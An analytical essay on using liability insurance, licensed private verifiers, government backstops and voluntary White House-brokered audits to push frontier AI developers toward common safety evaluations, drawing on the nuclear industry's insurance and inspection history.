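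Some developers can now afford much larger liabilities. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt companies such as Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, although it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but it couldn't pay for a disaster like the COVID-19 pandemic, which Trout and colleagues say caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone.

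Trout used to treat inability to pay as a main reason to require insurance, but he now puts more weight on the race between developers, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, not evidence, but it suggests that an insurer would need the power to refuse to insure a developer, not just to charge it more.

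### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers influencing companies with rare but catastrophic risks. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, directed claims to the operator and promised government help with losses above the insured amount. Today private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and reactor operators collectively cover about another $13 billion.

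Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect and rate each plant, and the rating can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. This suggests that separate groups of inspectors broadly agree about which plants are worse, though it doesn't prove that well-rated plants have fewer accidents.

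The insurers also seem to have been less complacent than the government's experts. In 1981 researchers worked backward from premiums and calculated that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one per 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate would mean an accident every four years, compared with one every 200 years under the report's. Trout cites a 1992 study of actual incidents as showing that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

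This comparison probably gives the insurers too much credit. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, after the government report but before the study of premiums, so the premiums may reflect that accident. Insurers also charge extra when a risk is uncertain, so their premiums imply more accidents than they actually expect. The United States has since run roughly 100 reactors for four decades without another meltdown, while a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor per year would imply about ten. But reactors became safer after 1979, so the insurers may have been right about the older ones.

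Three Mile Island is also an objection to relying on insurers at all. The law had required nuclear operators to carry insurance for more than 20 years, and the plant's operator was insured, but the accident still happened. Nobody can say whether uninsured operators would have done worse, because there were none.

The closest link between insurance and inspections came after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Later that year, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to belong to INPO. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No AI insurer is known to have similar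 power.

Fear of a second accident probably did more than insurance to make utilities accept these inspections, since one bad operator could turn the public against all of them. Insurance then made it costly to leave the arrangement. AI developers also share a reputation, but they compete for customers much more directly than regional utilities do, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model.

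The more serious difference is that utilities wouldn't build without insurance, whereas AI developers already have. Anthropic has made very large computing commitments while telling investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. An insurer can't stop a company from doing what it already does uninsured, unless the law requires the insurance.

Nuclear inspections became common even though serious accidents were so rare that there was little loss data. Insurers of frontier AI would also have little loss data. If six developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, insurers would expect one about every 17 years, far too rarely to check whether a safety test predicts them. They would have to rely on near misses and on whether independent inspectors agree.

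### Mandates, verifiers and government backstops

There are several proposals for giving insurers or other private bodies more influence. Trout wants a narrow insurance mandate, while Gregory Allen of CSIS proposes four measures to build an American market for AI insurance, including the NIST incident database. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Trout and colleagues also propose a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what insurers can bear. Each would probably spread different evaluations:

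| Proposal | Who would take part | Evaluations it would make common |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate and a mutual | The few most advanced developers | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; inspections of security and emergency plans |
| CSIS's measures | Mostly businesses adopting AI | Common incident reports, and perhaps tests for everyday failures |
| Licensed verifiers | Every company the law names | Any tests that show a company meets the government's targets |
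| Government backstop | Developers and their insurers | The government's own tests, some of them classified |

Trout's proposed mandate would require developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures, and developers couldn't use insurers they own. He expects ordinary insurers to charge 6 to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of this cover, and to refuse to sell much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to offer the cover together.

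At an annual premium of 8% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year. Ignoring expenses, that would be a fair price if the mutual expected to pay the full amount about once every 12 years. If inspections convinced it that once in 100 years was more realistic, the fair price would drop to $20 million. No test could prove that the risk was that low, but a possible saving of $140 million a year would give a developer a good reason to cooperate. With so few customers, the mutual could also spend months examining each one.

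The mutual's greater power would be to refuse cover, because a developer without cover couldn't legally operate. The mutual would therefore be much like a licensing agency owned by the companies it licenses. Its members could agree on tests that all of them already pass, or a majority could choose tests that hold back a competitor. The government would need to approve the minimum tests, just as it regulates nuclear plants as well as their insurers. Trout himself says that insurance can't replace regulation. He works for AIUC, which could benefit from a larger role for AI insurance, although AIUC didn't fund the article.

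Trout warns that a broad insurance mandate would achieve much less. If many companies had to buy $100 million of cover but policies could exclude catastrophes, insurers would exclude them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, and insurers would concentrate on routine failures. This could help standardize tests of AI agents that handle refunds, but it would give developers no new reason to test for disasters.

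CSIS's proposal instead aims to use insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Its incident database would affect frontier developers mainly if insurers could use it to see which models were involved in more failures.

Licensed verifiers wouldn't need claims data, and the government could withdraw a license from one that was too lenient. Verifiers could still use different tests, which would encourage better methods but make results harder to compare. A 2025 proposal by Dean Ball would make certification voluntary and protect certified developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a strong reason to take part, but their insurers would face fewer claims and have less reason to check whether certification was reliable.

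A backstop would mainly keep insurance available after a disaster. When insurers withdrew from terrorism risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before. If the law required developers to carry insurance, a similar withdrawal could halt frontier AI development.

The government could demand security measures and charge a fee in return for the backstop. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or weapons. Insurers could then share a common score without seeing dangerous details, but they couldn't check the method.

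Backstops can also encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues say the government's terrorism insurance program is a subsidy and that there is evidence it has created moral hazard, whereas the nuclear program has earned the government a modest net profit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that governments and insurers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. If an attacker used an AI model to shut down a power grid, for example, both sides would have to decide whether AI had caused the loss or only made an ordinary attack faster.

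### The White House auditors

Frontier developers may adopt common evaluations before any of these proposals becomes law. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) agreed with the White House on a safety plan that includes independent audits. The White House published the plan's deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

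These commitments cover companies that insurers struggle to reach, and they include deadlines. But they are voluntary, and the companies haven't agreed on when the auditors must finish. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as self-regulation. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later, but it would not be fined.

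The published deadlines also don't require the six auditors to use the same tests. One might repeat a developer's weapons tests, while another might only check that the developer had run them. The January standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt its own version. Even a shared pass mark would mean little if their tests differed.

Avani Desai, the head of the auditing firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from competitors who do less work. Both writers are auditors and would gain from rules that favor established firms. Even so, their concern is reasonable, because developers choose and presumably pay their auditors, much as websites paid for their privacy seals. Trout and colleagues say that Britain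 may have more than 500 firms offering AI assurance, few if any of which hold national accreditation.

Insurers could influence frontier AI developers if they had enough money at stake. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would want to choose the auditor and have someone repeat the most important tests. Today's insurers provide a few hundred million dollars of cover at most and largely exclude catastrophes, so they have much less reason to pay for that work.

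The government could make the audits comparable sooner by publishing a minimum set of tests and asking every auditor to report results in the same format. AISI and similar government testers could repeat some of the tests on each company's models. Insurers would then probably ask for the auditors' reports instead of inventing their own tests, as cyber insurers did with the payment card standard.
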